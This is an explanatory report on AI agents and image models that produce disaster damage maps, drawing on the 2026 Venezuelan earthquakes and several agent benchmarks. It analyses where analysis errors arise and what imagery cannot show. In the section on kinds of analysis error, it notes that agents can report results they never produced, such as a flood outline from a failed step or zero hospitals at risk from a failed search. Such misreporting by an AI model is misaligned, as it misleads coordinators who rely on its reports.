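# Human oversight of AI agents that make maps and analyses for disaster response

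## How disaster maps are made and where AI agents enter

After an earthquake, flood or fire, coordinators have to decide where to send help before anyone has seen most of the damage up close. Much of what they know in the first days comes from maps that analysts make from satellite and drone images. These maps show which buildings have collapsed, which roads are flooded and which hospitals an ambulance can still reach. Specialists used to do all of this work by hand. Image-recognition models now do part of it, and researchers have begun to build AI agents that could do nearly all of it. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans a task, calls software tools in sequence and uses each result to choose the next step. A coordinator types a question and gets back a damage map, a list of cut-off hospitals or an evacuation route.

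Human oversight of such an agent means that people can notice a doubtful map or analysis, question it, correct it and stop it before anyone acts on it. Sometimes they can do only some of these things. For example, a coordinator may distrust a map but have nobody to ask about it, or an analyst may find an error an hour after the relief trucks have left. Whether oversight works therefore depends a good deal on who handles the map between the initial question and the decision.

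### The Venezuelan earthquakes of June 2026

Several of the mapping systems now in use were used after two earthquakes struck northern Venezuela on 24 June 2026. The first, of magnitude 7.2, struck at about 18:04 local time, and the second, of magnitude 7.5, followed some 40 seconds later. *Supporting the International Response*, by UN-SPIDER, the UN programme that brings satellite data to disaster agencies, describes them as the strongest in the country in more than 125 years. IANS's *Venezuela reports 6,438 deaths from June twin earthquakes* (2026) places the epicentres in the western state of Yaracuy and in La Guaira, the coastal state that suffered most. The main shock was only about 10 km deep, and the Pan American Health Organization's *Situation Report No.1* (2026) estimates that 3.9 million people felt severe shaking.

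After the twin earthquakes in Venezuela in June 2026, official figures took weeks to show the scale of the disaster. IMPACT Initiatives (2026), which collects data for aid agencies, gave a count of at least 589 dead on 26 June. Three days later, the UN's humanitarian coordination office (OCHA) reported 1,719 in its *Situation Report No. 7* (2026). The toll had reached 6,509 by 24 August, according to the news aggregator Wiredesk's *Venezuela earthquake death toll passes 6,500 two months after twin quakes* (2026). OCHA knew of at least 855 affected buildings on 29 June. By 17 August, inspectors had visited 59,109, and Xinhua's *Venezuela reports 6,438 deaths from June twin earthquakes* (2026) lists 34,680 as habitable, 13,733 as having restricted access and 10,696 as high-risk. The two building counts use different categories, so they can't be compared directly. Still, reports from the ground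 covered only a small part of the damage in the week when rescuers had the best chance of finding people alive, and maps made from images are meant to fill that gap.

### From a question to a decision

One of the first damage maps of this disaster covered Playa Verde, in La Guaira, and UN-SPIDER describes most of the path it took.

A disaster map starts with a question from an emergency operations centre, where officials run the response. The incident commander, who has authority over the operation, or an aid coordinator may ask which neighbourhoods lost the most buildings, because there are only enough search teams for a few of them that night. An information manager turns the question into an order for a map, specifying the area, date, kind of damage and deadline. In Venezuela, the government asked for international help, and OCHA sent an assessment and coordination team and activated an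 analysis cell. So many organisations took part that the cell had to open a subgroup just for satellite images.

Next, someone has to find the images. The International Charter "Space and Major Disasters" is an agreement under which space agencies supply images free after a disaster. Venezuela's space agency, ABAE, managed the Charter's work in this case. The European Union's Copernicus Emergency Management Service also supplied maps, and UN-SPIDER collected about 120 more images from satellite operators and research bodies. At this step an analyst also chooses the other layers the map will need, such as building outlines, roads and hospitals. A poor choice of images or layers will affect every later step.

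IGAC, Colombia's geographic institute, did the analysis for Playa Verde, and its map compares satellite images from before and after the earthquakes. Copernicus and UNOSAT, the United Nations Satellite Centre, have long had experts make their maps in this way. The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, or HOT, organises volunteers who trace buildings and roads online. In *HASTE*, a report on Microsoft's damage-mapping platform, Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) value both approaches but find them hard to extend to every building in a large city on the first day, which is the practical reason for automating the work.

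The finished product goes out as a printable sheet or as a data layer that others can load into their own maps. Information managers then pass it on. In La Guaira, a coordination centre with its own search-and-rescue cell was one of the places where such products could lead to orders.

Few accounts describe how a map was eventually used, but UN Global Pulse, the UN's innovation lab, gives one from Jamaica. After Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, UNOSAT published a damage map made with the help of an image model. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) used the map to calculate the amount and location of debris, which totalled more than 4.8 million tonnes, and the prime minister referred to the analysis when briefing parliament. By then the figure had passed through several offices, far from anyone who had looked at the images and could have said which districts had doubtful results.

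MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2025) found that satellite imagery supports early decisions in the United States only in the most severe incidents.

### Pixels, outlines and damage labels

A satellite image is a grid of pixels, each holding a measurement of the light or radar signal that came back from one patch of ground. The size of that patch limits how much detail the image can show. Some of the Venezuelan images had pixels half a metre across, so a house ten metres square filled 400 of them. In an image with five-metre pixels, the same house fills four, which can show that something is there but are too few to judge the condition of its roof.

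Software stores map features differently, with a hospital as a point, a road as a line and a building as a closed outline called its footprint. It attaches facts to these shapes, such as a name or a number of beds. A spatial analysis is a calculation on this location data, such as finding which hospital points fall inside the outline of a flood.

Both kinds of data need a coordinate system, which links numbers to places on the ground. Latitude and longitude are given in degrees, which work well for storing locations but not for measuring distances, because a degree of longitude spans about 111 km at the equator and only half that at 60 degrees north. To find every hospital within five kilometres of a flood, an analyst first converts the layers to a coordinate system that uses metres.

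A damage map joins the grid to the outlines. In one of the two methods that Robinson and colleagues describe, an image model classifies every pixel, and the software then computes for each footprint

damage fraction = pixels classified as damaged ÷ valid pixels in the footprint.

If the model classifies 100 of the house's 400 pixels as damaged, the fraction is 0.25. Somebody still has to decide whether a building with that fraction counts as damaged. That final grade is the damage label. xBD, a widely used research dataset, has four labels (none, minor, major, destroyed), while many emergency maps have only "damaged" and "intact". Venezuela's inspectors used green, yellow and red tags, which show whether people may go back inside rather than how damaged the building is.

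### Precision and recall

The usual way to grade a damage map is to compare it with ground truth, the condition inspectors find on site. Suppose a town has 1,000 buildings, 100 of them damaged, and a map marks 80 as damaged.

| | Damaged on inspection | Undamaged on inspection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as damaged | 60 | 20 (false alarms) | 80 |
| Not marked | 40 (misses) | 880 | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

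Precision is the share of marked buildings that are truly damaged, here 60 of 80, or 75%. Recall is the share of truly damaged buildings that the map marks, here 60 of 100, or 60%. A rescue team that drives to the marked buildings will notice low precision, because it will find many of them undamaged. Low recall is harder to notice, because nobody drives to the 40 damaged buildings that the map missed.

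Accuracy, the share of all buildings labeled correctly, is a poor guide. It is 94% in this example, but a map that marked no buildings as damaged would still score 90%. If the analyst lowers the threshold, the damage fraction at which a building counts as "damaged", the map will mark more buildings, and recall will generally rise while precision falls.

Real maps vary widely on both measures. After a tornado in Rolling Fork, Mississippi, in 2023, a model that Microsoft's lab had trained for that event reached 86% precision and 80% recall against field inspections. On the lab's map of the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey, outside evaluators found a recall of only 43% for damaged health facilities. Robinson and colleagues report both results and warn that most of their other figures come from disasters with no field survey. In those cases, an expert labels a sample of buildings from the same imagery,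 so the score measures agreement with that expert's reading, not with the actual state of the buildings.

### Image models, fixed chains and agents

"AI" in disaster mapping can mean three rather different things, and they leave people with different things to check.

An image model performs one perception task, such as marking damaged buildings in a satellite image. It does not choose the image or decide what the result is for.

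A fixed processing chain runs such models and other programs in an order engineers set in advance. One example is UNOSAT's tool, which is part of a UN initiative called DISHA and uses Google's models. It follows the same steps for each disaster. The analyst uploads images from before and after the disaster and outlines the area of interest. One model then finds the building footprints, another scores the damage, and the software selects a sample for validation.

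In an agent, the language model chooses the steps. *GeoFaham* (Danish, Hacheme and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system built for disaster questions, such as whether hospitals near a flood can still be reached. No single dataset answers this, so the system has to combine the flood's outline, the hospitals and the road network, using valid distances. A coordinating model, the Orchestrator, can call on four specialist agents. One queries spatial databases, one fetches map features from OpenStreetMap, one searches catalogues of satellite images, and one writes and runs code to analyse the images. The Orchestrator first lists the facts of the request and drafts a plan, then records what the specialists deliver. If a step fails or a needed layer is missing, it makes a new plan.

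In this design, the system keeps map layers and images in a separate store and gives the language model a short identifier with a summary of the area, the dates and the type of data. Layers with thousands of outlines, or images of several gigabytes, are too large for the model's input. Ordinary mapping software does the geometry. Because the model receives only summaries of the stored data, its assessment of its own progress is based largely on descriptions of maps.

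Experts can test a fixed chain of processing steps before the season starts, learn where it tends to fail, and print a warning about it on every map. An agent may choose different steps for each question, or for the same question on another day, so a reviewer has to check the steps as well as the result each time, during the emergency. But an agent also lets a coordinator with no mapping specialist on hand get an answer to a question that no engineer foresaw.

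### What responders use now

The systems with a record in real disasters are image models and fixed chains, with people at several points along the way.

Microsoft's HASTE is the best documented. An analyst draws a few examples of damaged and intact buildings on the new image, and the platform trains a small model for that scene. This takes one to two hours. In a faster method, the analyst clicks on a handful of buildings and the platform scores the rest in seconds. Robinson and colleagues count 31 events since early 2023 that HASTE and its forerunners supported. After the earthquakes in Venezuela, the platform covered about 72,000 buildings along the coast of La Guaira, marking 3,000 as unknown because of cloud and flagging 8,400 as damaged. Two days after the earthquakes, Pulzo's *Gigante tecnológico usó inteligencia artificial para rescate de desaparecidos en Venezuela* (2026) reported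 on a first map, which covered more than 29,000 buildings in Catia La Mar. Ya Libnan's *When disaster strikes, AI helps rescuers find where help is needed most* (2026) relays a statement by Microsoft, the platform's supplier, that Catholic Relief Services and Caritas Venezuela used the maps to decide which areas to help first.

UNOSAT has used the DISHA tool in 11 activations across nine countries since late 2025. For Hurricane Melissa, the tool gave preliminary damage scores to over 385,000 buildings, according to UN Global Pulse.

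HOT's fAIr draws building outlines on an image so that volunteers can correct them instead of tracing from scratch, and it can also predict damage. According to a post by AWS, HOT's cloud supplier, and one of HOT's engineers, early responders in Venezuela had its output within 24 hours. HOT combined the predictions with Microsoft's and had volunteers check them before releasing any as final data, so the earliest users probably worked from unchecked predictions.

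UNDP's RAPIDA is more an assessment service than a single program. It combines satellite images, AI, spatial analysis and reports from the ground to produce a first assessment within 72 hours. Qehaja, who leads the UNDP team for such assessments, describes in *Better crisis data, faster recovery* how drone surveys and engineers' inspections later refined the assessment for Venezuela, where the final debris estimate was 2.1 million tonnes.

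CLARKE, a system from Texas A&M University, uses drone images to grade damage to buildings and roads within minutes and helps crews find routes around it. The university reports in *Texas A&M disaster-response AI gains national recognition, expanded use among emergency responders* (2026) that 125 responders from 63 agencies have trained on the system, but it names only the deployments after hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. Tom Manzini, one of CLARKE's developers, said in Data-Smart City Solutions' *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data* that emergency managers tolerate errors better than the team had feared, and that in tabletop exercises in Florida they were open to 50% accuracy if the information came within a day. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the errors would be misses.

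UN-SPIDER's *Mapping Disaster Resilience* (2026), a survey of practice in its network, finds that many national disaster agencies still depend on reading images by eye or on improvised scripts.

### Agents so far

Google's Earth AI is a family of models and datasets, and Google has also built agents that work across them. Matias and Brandt (2026), in *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience*, list only specialised tools for use in crises, such as flood forecasts, wildfire boundaries and the damage model SKAI.

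The other agents come from research. GeoFaham's results come from 40 test questions about 17 past disasters. *GeoDisaster* (2026) is a benchmark for teams of agents that measure burned areas or summarise building damage. *DisasterAgent* (2026) writes disaster reports from images, and lists earlier agents that pass a user's question to a specialised damage model. *Empowering LLM Agents with Geospatial Awareness* (2025) supplies language models with live map data for wildfire response. UN-SPIDER's survey includes one agent-based design, DT4LC. Manzini, whose tool has been used in two hurricanes, hopes that generative AI will merge many sources into one dashboard for commanders in the coming years.

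None of these publications, up to December 2026, reports responders acting on a map made by a true agent, but this may still have happened. Danish and colleagues compared GeoFaham with Codex and Claude Code, general coding agents that anyone can buy, and the better of the two scored 0.879 against GeoFaham's 0.940. An analyst short of time in an operations centre could already ask one of them to make a map, and the resulting map might not show how it was made.

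## How an agent produces a plausible but wrong map

When a mapping program breaks, it usually stops and prints an error message, so the analyst knows there is no map yet. An analysis error is a step that runs without an error message but answers a different question from the one the coordinator asked. Suppose a coordinator asks which clinics lie inside the flooded area, and the agent lists the clinics inside the district where the flood happened. Every clinic on the list exists, the map draws correctly, and the software has done what the agent told it to do.

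Such errors are common when language models write mapping code. Xiao, Xiao and Zhang (2026), in *GeoContra*, gave two models 7,079 tasks with real map data from around Boston, such as finding the walking time to the nearest hospital. Of DeepSeek-V4's programs, 90.9% ran, but only 47.6% ran and followed the task's geographic rules. For Kimi-K2.5 the figures were 94.7% and 57.7%. One program ran without trouble but returned negative travel times. Others measured distance in a straight line where the task called for a route along streets. The true share of wrong results may be higher, because the checking software tested for broken rules and did not compare every result with a known correct answer. The models in this study wrote each program all at once instead of working step by step, but an agent that writes its own code can make the same mistakes.

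### Kinds of analysis error

An agent can map the wrong area by using a city or county boundary in place of the disaster's extent. The boundary is often easier to find by name, but it rarely matches the outline of a flood or fire. Danish and colleagues, who built the agent system GeoFaham, list this substitution among the failures they test for. An agent can also confuse places that share a name, such as Valencia in Spain, which flooded in October 2024, and Valencia in Venezuela.

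A wrong image date is just as easy to miss. If an agent searches too early a date range, its "after" image may come from the day before the earthquake and show an intact town. Damage from fires and floods also grows from day to day. The database in GeoFaham's tests holds three damage records for the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, dated 8, 9 and 10 January 2025. An agent that takes the first match for the name may miss two days of destruction.

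Agents seem to be worse at choosing the right place and date than at writing working code. In the same tests, a language model graded each run on several scales from 0 to 1. The general coding agents scored at most 0.934 for working code, 0.853 for choosing the right data, and 0.779 for the logic of place and time.

A wrong coordinate system distorts distances and areas but leaves every feature in its proper place on the map. The buffer example below shows how.

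Damage labels reach the agent as numbers, so it can easily pick the wrong damage class. An image model may label each pixel 1, 2 or 3 for minor damage, major damage or destruction. Another tool may then reduce these labels to two values, 255 for the pixels of interest and 0 for the rest. If the agent still asks the next tool for pixels with the value 3, the tool finds none, and the map shows no destroyed buildings. The agent also has to decide which labels a word like "affected" covers.

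Halfway through a task, an agent has usually made several layers, perhaps one of all buildings, one of damaged buildings and one of the flood. It can then pass the wrong layer to the next step. If it uses all buildings when the question is about damaged ones, the count will be too high, but the result will still look like a map of buildings near a flood.

The benchmark *GeoDisaster* includes a case in which a team of agents used the wrong measure. The agents had to identify which of four quadrants in an image of damage from Hurricane Michael had the largest area of severely damaged buildings. The correct answer was Q1, with 18 buildings covering 68,108 square metres, but the agents chose Q2, with 20 buildings covering only 43,614 square metres. Every tool call had succeeded, and the results included the correct figure for Q1, but the agents ranked the quadrants by number of buildings instead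 of by area.

In another *GeoDisaster* example, a tool measured the flooded share of a radar image from Ghana as 0.536728 per cent. An agent team without special training misread the percentage as a fraction and reported 53.67 per cent.

An agent can also report a result that it never produced. For example, a planned step to draw a flood outline may fail, yet the final answer treats the outline as if it existed. GeoFaham has built-in checks against this. Similarly, if a search for hospitals fails and the agent reads the missing answer as zero, it will tell the coordinator that no hospital is at risk.

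### A buffer in the wrong coordinate system

A buffer is the zone within a set distance of a feature. Suppose a chemical tank leaks in Los Angeles, at about 34 degrees north, and a coordinator wants a map of everyone within 1,000 metres. The agent's layers use Web Mercator, the coordinate system of most online maps. Its coordinates are in metres, so the agent sets the buffer distance to 1,000 and the software draws it.

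Those metres match metres on the ground only at the equator. Further north or south, Web Mercator stretches the map by a factor of 1 ÷ cos(latitude), so a distance in its units covers less ground:

ground distance = 1,000 m × cos 34° ≈ 829 m.

The area shrinks by the square of the same factor:

share of the intended area = (cos 34°)² ≈ 0.69.

The buffer therefore leaves out about 31% of the zone the coordinator asked for. If 3,000 people are spread evenly within the true 1,000 metres, about 940 of them are outside the buffer.

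The map still looks normal. The background streets are stretched by the same amount as the buffer, so the zone appears as a circle around the tank, and the legend gives its radius as 1,000 m. A buffer of 1,000 degrees would be much easier to notice, because it would be larger than the Earth.

The mistake does more harm at higher latitudes. In La Guaira, on the Venezuelan coast, the same buffer would reach 983 metres and leave out about 3% of the area. At 60 degrees north, it would reach only 500 metres and leave out 75%. A team that tested its agent in Venezuela might never notice the mistake, and could then use the same steps in Los Angeles.

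Coordinate mistakes may not be the most common kind. In *GISAgentBench*, Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 349 mapping tasks adapted from questions that working analysts had posted in an online forum. They traced only 2.8% of the failed runs to a missing or faulty coordinate conversion, although 244 of the tasks contained a trap of that kind.

### The DORA benchmark

*Can LLM Agents Respond to Disasters?* (Wang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on disaster work in much more detail. Its benchmark, DORA, published in May 2026, has 515 tasks that experts wrote based on 45 real disaster events. For each task, the agent receives a question, a set of images and map layers, and a library of 108 tools. Some tools are image models that mark floods or damaged buildings. Others measure areas, find routes or draw maps. The agent has to decide which tools to call, in what order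 and with what inputs. The experts also wrote a correct sequence of tool calls for every task, averaging 6.8 steps.

The agents ran on 13 language models. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the highest average score, 53.74%, followed by Qwen3.5-397B, MiMo-V2-Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026), which re-examines the results, notes that these six lie within 2.57 points of one another, so their order means little. MiniMax-M2.7, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.4 and Step-3.5-Flash scored between 46% and 49%. GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-35B scored lowest, at 38%, 35% and 24%. Two models that looked at the images without tools scored about 18%.

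The experts' own tool sequences scored 80.48%, short of 100% because the image models sometimes marked the wrong pixels. Wang and colleagues produced the reference answers from damage and flood outlines that people had drawn by hand, but they ran the expert sequences with the same image models that the agents had to use. Roughly 20 points of the best agent's shortfall therefore match the points lost to image-model errors even when every step is right. The other 27 points reflect the agent's own choices of steps and inputs.

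The scoring was fairly lenient. A number counted as correct if it was within 20% of the reference, so an agent could report anything from 80 to 120 collapsed buildings when the answer was 100. An outline passed if its overlap with the reference was at least half of the total area the two covered. A flood map that left out half the flood could pass, and so could the Los Angeles buffer, which covers 69% of its intended zone and nothing outside it. A score of 53.74% therefore does not mean that a responder could safely act on 53.74% of the answers.

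Agents did much worse when a task combined images with other map data. They scored between 52% and 59% on tasks that needed only ordinary optical images, but between 18% and 27% on tasks that added OpenStreetMap layers, such as roads and facilities. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the extra layers may not explain the whole drop. A coordinator who wants a list of hospitals that have been cut off needs this combination of data.

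Wang and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause. The table gives each cause, and each subcategory that *Trust Before Autonomy* lists, as a share of all failures.

| What went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| **Combining the steps** | **56.3%** |
| Passing the wrong earlier layer to a tool | 38.5% |
| Leaving out a spatial step, such as a buffer or an overlap | 12.8% |
| Using a tool for the wrong hazard | 3.5% |
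| Confusing length with area | 1.5% |
| **Interpreting damage terms and codes** | **20.3%** |
| Using codes that an earlier step had changed | 14.3% |
| Choosing the wrong damage grades for a term | 6.0% |
| **Matching tools to data** | **14.8%** |
| Using pixel-grid operations where the task needed outlines | 9.1% |
| Confusing types of image or pixel sizes | 5.7% |
| **Not classified** | **8.6%** |

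Using the wrong intermediate layer is by far the largest single cause. Wang and colleagues found further evidence for this when they gave three of the models the experts' list of tools in the right order but left them to work out the inputs. Scores rose by only 1.08 points for Gemma 4 31B, 1.97 for Gemini 3.0 Flash and 4.40 for MiniMax-M2.7. Gemini followed the order much more closely than before, but its inputs matched the experts' only about 53% of the time. A correct list of the tools an agent used is therefore weak evidence that its map is right, unless the list also shows which layers and settings went into each tool.

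Two changes to how the agent works helped a little, and a third hurt. When Gemma 4 31B had to write a full plan before starting, its score rose from 51.17% to 54.41%, slightly above Gemini's, but the average time per task rose from 80 to 179 seconds. When it reviewed its own attempts instead, its score rose by 1.57 points. Planning its tool calls without seeing any intermediate results lowered its score by almost 7 points.

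### Why other tests give such different scores

An emergency office choosing an agent could read that agents get a third of their tasks right, or that they get more than 90% right. These figures come from tests that measure different things.

| Test | Tasks scored | Best general-purpose agent or model | How the scoring works |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | 515 | 53.74% | Numbers may differ by 20%, and outlines need to overlap by half |
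| GeoFaham-Bench | 40 | 0.879 | A language model grades the answer, method and presentation, with partial credit |
| GeoDisaster | 292 | 61.99% | A language model grades the answer, and most numbers may differ by 10% |
| GISAgentBench | 349 | 32.7% | The whole output file has to match, and numbers may differ by 0.01% |

GeoFaham's score of 0.940 comes from tasks that its designers wrote, and answer accuracy makes up only 17.5% of it. The rest covers such things as completeness, following the rules, and leaving a clear record of the method, and nearly every system did well on some of these. On answer accuracy alone, GeoFaham scored 0.876 and the best coding agent, Codex, scored 0.766. Both scores are still much higher than those on DORA, perhaps because partly correct answers earned partial credit and many of the tasks began with a finished damage or flood map. On DORA, the agent usually has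 to make that map first.

GeoFaham's results also show that performance depends heavily on the software around the language model. Codex and another coding agent, OpenCode, both ran on GPT-5.1, yet OpenCode scored only 0.586 for answer accuracy. GeoFaham used GPT-5.1 for its most demanding roles and the older GPT-4o for the others. Testing a language model in one agent therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will perform in another.

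*GeoDisaster* shows the effect of training. GPT-5.5, working alone, answered 61.99% of its questions correctly. A team of agents built on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, scored 22.93% before training and 90.11% afterwards. The training and test tasks came from the same benchmark, belonged to the same five families, and used the same 18 tools. The result shows that a small model can learn a known set of disaster analyses very well, but it is much weaker evidence of how the system would handle a question that nobody prepared it for.

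A shortage of disaster examples in training may partly explain why agents do poorly on disaster tasks, but it can't fully explain it. *Trust Before Autonomy* cites another benchmark of satellite-image tasks, in which disasters make up about 17% of the test set but only 2.7% of the training set. On that benchmark, the agent OpenEarthAgent scored 24.7 on disaster assessment and 51.9 on urban planning. But the gap was nearly as large for GPT-5, a general model, which scored 21.8 and 52.4.

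GISAgentBench is the strictest of the four. Its tasks cover general mapping work, including terrain and flood plains, and take 11.7 steps on average. The best agent, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 32.7% of them. Only 2.9% of its tool calls returned an error, so an operator who watched for error messages would have had little warning that it had failed the other two thirds of the tasks. In another failed run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to place a point inside each neighbourhood of the San Francisco Bay Area. All 14 of its tool calls succeeded, but it placed the points before converting the coordinates instead of afterwards, and the points differed from those in the reference answer.

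Those points were inside the right neighbourhoods, though, and would have been good enough for many purposes. On a second measure, which gives credit for close answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.663. The strict score therefore exaggerates how often an agent's map would mislead somebody. A few of the tasks may also be faulty. Pothuri and colleagues attribute 13.8% of the failed runs partly to tasks that every model got wrong in the same way.

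Their list of causes looks different from DORA's, in which wrong inputs were the main problem. A necessary step was missing in 28.3% of the failed runs, and the steps were in the wrong order in 18.4%. In 9.9%, the agent worked out much of the answer but never saved the file. Wrong settings or formulas accounted for only 7.8%. Another 14.1% of the failed runs contained all the right steps in a valid order but still gave a wrong result, and the list of tools doesn't show why. Some of those may well have used the wrong layer, so the findings may conflict less than they seem to.

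### How small errors add up

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If it gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes at different steps are independent, it completes a task of n steps correctly with probability

pⁿ.

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right will correctly complete a three-step task 86% of the time and a twelve-step task 54% of the time (0.95¹²). The tasks in DORA that ask for a situation report average about twelve steps. To get 95% of these reports right, the agent could make no more than about one mistake in 234 steps.

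DORA's results show a steep decline of this kind. The leading agents came within 7% of the expert sequences on tasks of two or three steps but fell 56% behind on tasks of 11 or more. Harder images don't explain the difference, because the expert sequences scored higher on the long tasks than on the short ones.

The formula is only a rough guide because mistakes are seldom independent and often cluster. An agent that misunderstands a damage code will probably misuse it every time it comes up, so one run may contain five mistakes and the next none. If all the mistakes fell in the same 5% of runs, the agent would complete 95% of its twelve-step tasks correctly. Results from DORA may reflect this effect. Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 60.40% on tasks that follow a disaster over several dates, which are long but repeat the same few steps for each date. It scored 45.31% on situation reports, which need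 many different tools.

Agents can also correct some mistakes that the software reports, such as a broken query or a missing file. In one set of GeoFaham's tests, a step failed in this way in 33.8% of runs, and the system recovered every time. Analysis errors produce no error message, so recovery rates like this one probably don't apply to them.

Dependence between steps can also make matters worse. A wrong layer changes what the agent sees next, and the agent may choose later steps to suit it. On DORA's longest tasks, an agent 56% behind the experts scored at most 44%, which is below the 54% that the formula gives for twelve steps with a 95% chance of success each. The agents may have got fewer than 95% of their steps right, or one mistake may have led to others. The published scores don't distinguish between the two.

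### Newer models

These scores will soon be out of date. GeoFaham's report came out in November 2026, but its agents ran on GPT-5.1, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The strongest general model in *GeoDisaster*, from June, was GPT-5.5. GISAgentBench's July 2026 runs used Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. Developers have since released stronger models, which none of the four tests covers.

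GISAgentBench suggests that a newer, stronger model could solve many of the tasks that the compared models failed. Pothuri and colleagues left Claude Fable 5 out of the comparison and used it to write the reference solutions for all 349 tasks, which three mapping experts then reviewed step by step. This was not a fair test, because Fable 5 could also run its own code to check the answers, and the team removed tasks that had no workable solution.

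A better language model should choose the wrong layer or date less often, but choosing better steps would not correct the pixels that the image models mark wrongly. On DORA, even the experts' sequences of steps reached only about 80% with the image models available.

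## What imagery can and cannot show about damage

An agent can pick the right place, date and layer and still return a wrong damage map, because the damage labels it uses may be wrong. People or image models assign those labels by judging buildings from overhead images. A label can be wrong because the person or model misread the image, because the image doesn't show the damage, or because the map's damage scale doesn't match the one that inspectors or other maps use.

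Misreadings, hidden damage and mismatched damage scales need different remedies. A second reader may catch a misreading, but if the damage is under the roof, both readers will see an intact roof. Finding that damage requires another view, perhaps from the street or inside the building. If two scales don't match, someone has to work out which grades correspond, and sharper images won't help. Even if an agent makes no analysis errors, all three problems carry over from its inputs into its results, and a record of its tool calls would not reveal them.

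### Misread images

People often disagree about what a satellite image shows. *Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2026) followed 74,128 building labels through two rounds of checking. The 187 annotators, nearly all school students, graded building damage in images from drones, crewed aircraft and satellites, mostly after hurricanes. One reviewer checked each image, and a committee then settled the final labels.

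The committee's label differed from the annotator's for 36.95% of buildings in satellite images and 25.27% in images from crewed aircraft. Even after a single reviewer had checked the labels, the committee changed 20.86% of satellite labels, 14.05% of crewed-aircraft labels and 6.85% of drone labels, most of which the reviewer had left alone. Nobody visited the buildings, so these figures measure disagreement, which may differ from the true error. The three kinds of image also covered different disasters and had different annotators, so sharpness may not explain the whole difference. Image models are trained on labels like these, often with less checking. For the xBD dataset, experts reviewed only a 4% sample after a basic check of all the labels.

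Damage tends to cluster, so an image model can score well by relying on a building's surroundings instead of the building itself. In *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026), Guo, Wan and colleagues tested nine models for this weakness. They moved images of intact buildings into damaged surroundings without changing the buildings' pixels. In disasters other than floods, the models then classified 73% to 87% of these buildings as damaged. In unaltered images, all nine models missed between a third and a half of the damaged buildings that stood among mostly intact ones.

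Benchmark scores barely reflect this problem, because buildings that differ from their neighbours make up only 3.6% of xBD's test set. They can be far more common in a real disaster. In the Turkish town of İslahiye, 75 of the 176 buildings damaged in the 2023 earthquakes had mostly intact neighbours. A coordinator who relies on such a model may miss a collapsed apartment block on an otherwise undamaged street. Guo and colleagues built an add-on that gives more weight to the building itself. It cut false alarms from damaged surroundings by 40% to 69%, but it still found at most 39% of isolated damaged buildings in a synthetic test.

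### Hidden damage and mismatched scales

Satellite images taken from directly overhead show mostly roofs. A roof may look unchanged even when columns have cracked or rooms have flooded. Some apartment buildings have a soft storey, typically a ground floor with shopfronts or parking beneath floors with solid walls. If that storey gives way in an earthquake, the floors above can drop onto it with the roof still whole.

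Mismatched damage scales can cause confusion even when the image is clear. Maps that follow Copernicus's guidelines grade buildings as destroyed, damaged, possibly damaged or not damaged, while xBD uses destroyed, major, minor and no damage. Both scales have four grades, so an agent that combines two maps might match them in order and turn "possibly damaged" into "minor damage". But Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, point out that "possibly damaged" expresses uncertainty rather than a physical state. The building could be sound or close to collapse. Some researchers count such buildings as intact, which also discards the uncertainty.

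In a flood, xBD's grades largely describe the water around a building. Its minor damage grade includes "water surrounding structure" and its major damage grade includes "surrounded by water/mud", so two careful annotators could easily grade the same house differently. A house that stayed dry inside could also count as damaged.

Venezuela's inspectors use coloured tags to grade habitability, and these tags don't match either scale. An image reader may label a house with cracked columns under an intact roof "no damage" while an inspector gives it a red tag, and both can be right about what they saw.

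### The Typhoon Haiyan study

Human mappers made the best-documented error in a crisis map. Typhoon Haiyan struck the central Philippines on 8 November 2013. At the request of the American Red Cross, HOT's volunteers studied satellite images taken 7 to 10 days after the storm and tagged buildings as undamaged, damaged or destroyed. The Red Cross and REACH, an initiative of IMPACT Initiatives and partners, then sent local university students to inspect 1,340 of these buildings in six municipalities. The students' maps did not show the volunteers' damage tags, so the tags could not influence the inspections.

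IMPACT Initiatives' *Groundtruthing Open Street Map Building Damage Assessment* (2014) reports that volunteers and inspectors agreed on only 36% of buildings.

| Condition | Share according to volunteers | Share according to inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | 32.76% | 14.00% |
| Major damage | 29.19% | 39.24% |
| No damage or partial damage | 38.05% | 46.77% |

The volunteers overstated the number of destroyed buildings by 134%. Of the buildings they tagged as destroyed, only 16% were destroyed, and 15% had no damage. Their "undamaged" tags were right more often, but half of the buildings with that tag had major damage or were destroyed.

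An agreement of 36% is hardly better than chance. If someone had handed out the volunteers' labels at random, in the same proportions, about 34% would have matched the inspectors' findings:

(0.3276 × 0.1400) + (0.2919 × 0.3924) + (0.3805 × 0.4677) ≈ 0.34.

Researchers often correct for chance agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The Haiyan figures give a kappa of about 0.03. IMPACT Initiatives cites a study of the 2010 Haiti earthquake that found 0.22 for satellite images and 0.31 for images from aircraft.

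The table only partly supports the claim in the report's summary that the volunteers generally understated damage, with the city of Tacloban as the main exception. The volunteers did understate damage to many individual buildings, particularly those they tagged as undamaged. But they placed 62% of all buildings in the two damaged categories, compared with the inspectors' 53%, so their overall total was too high.

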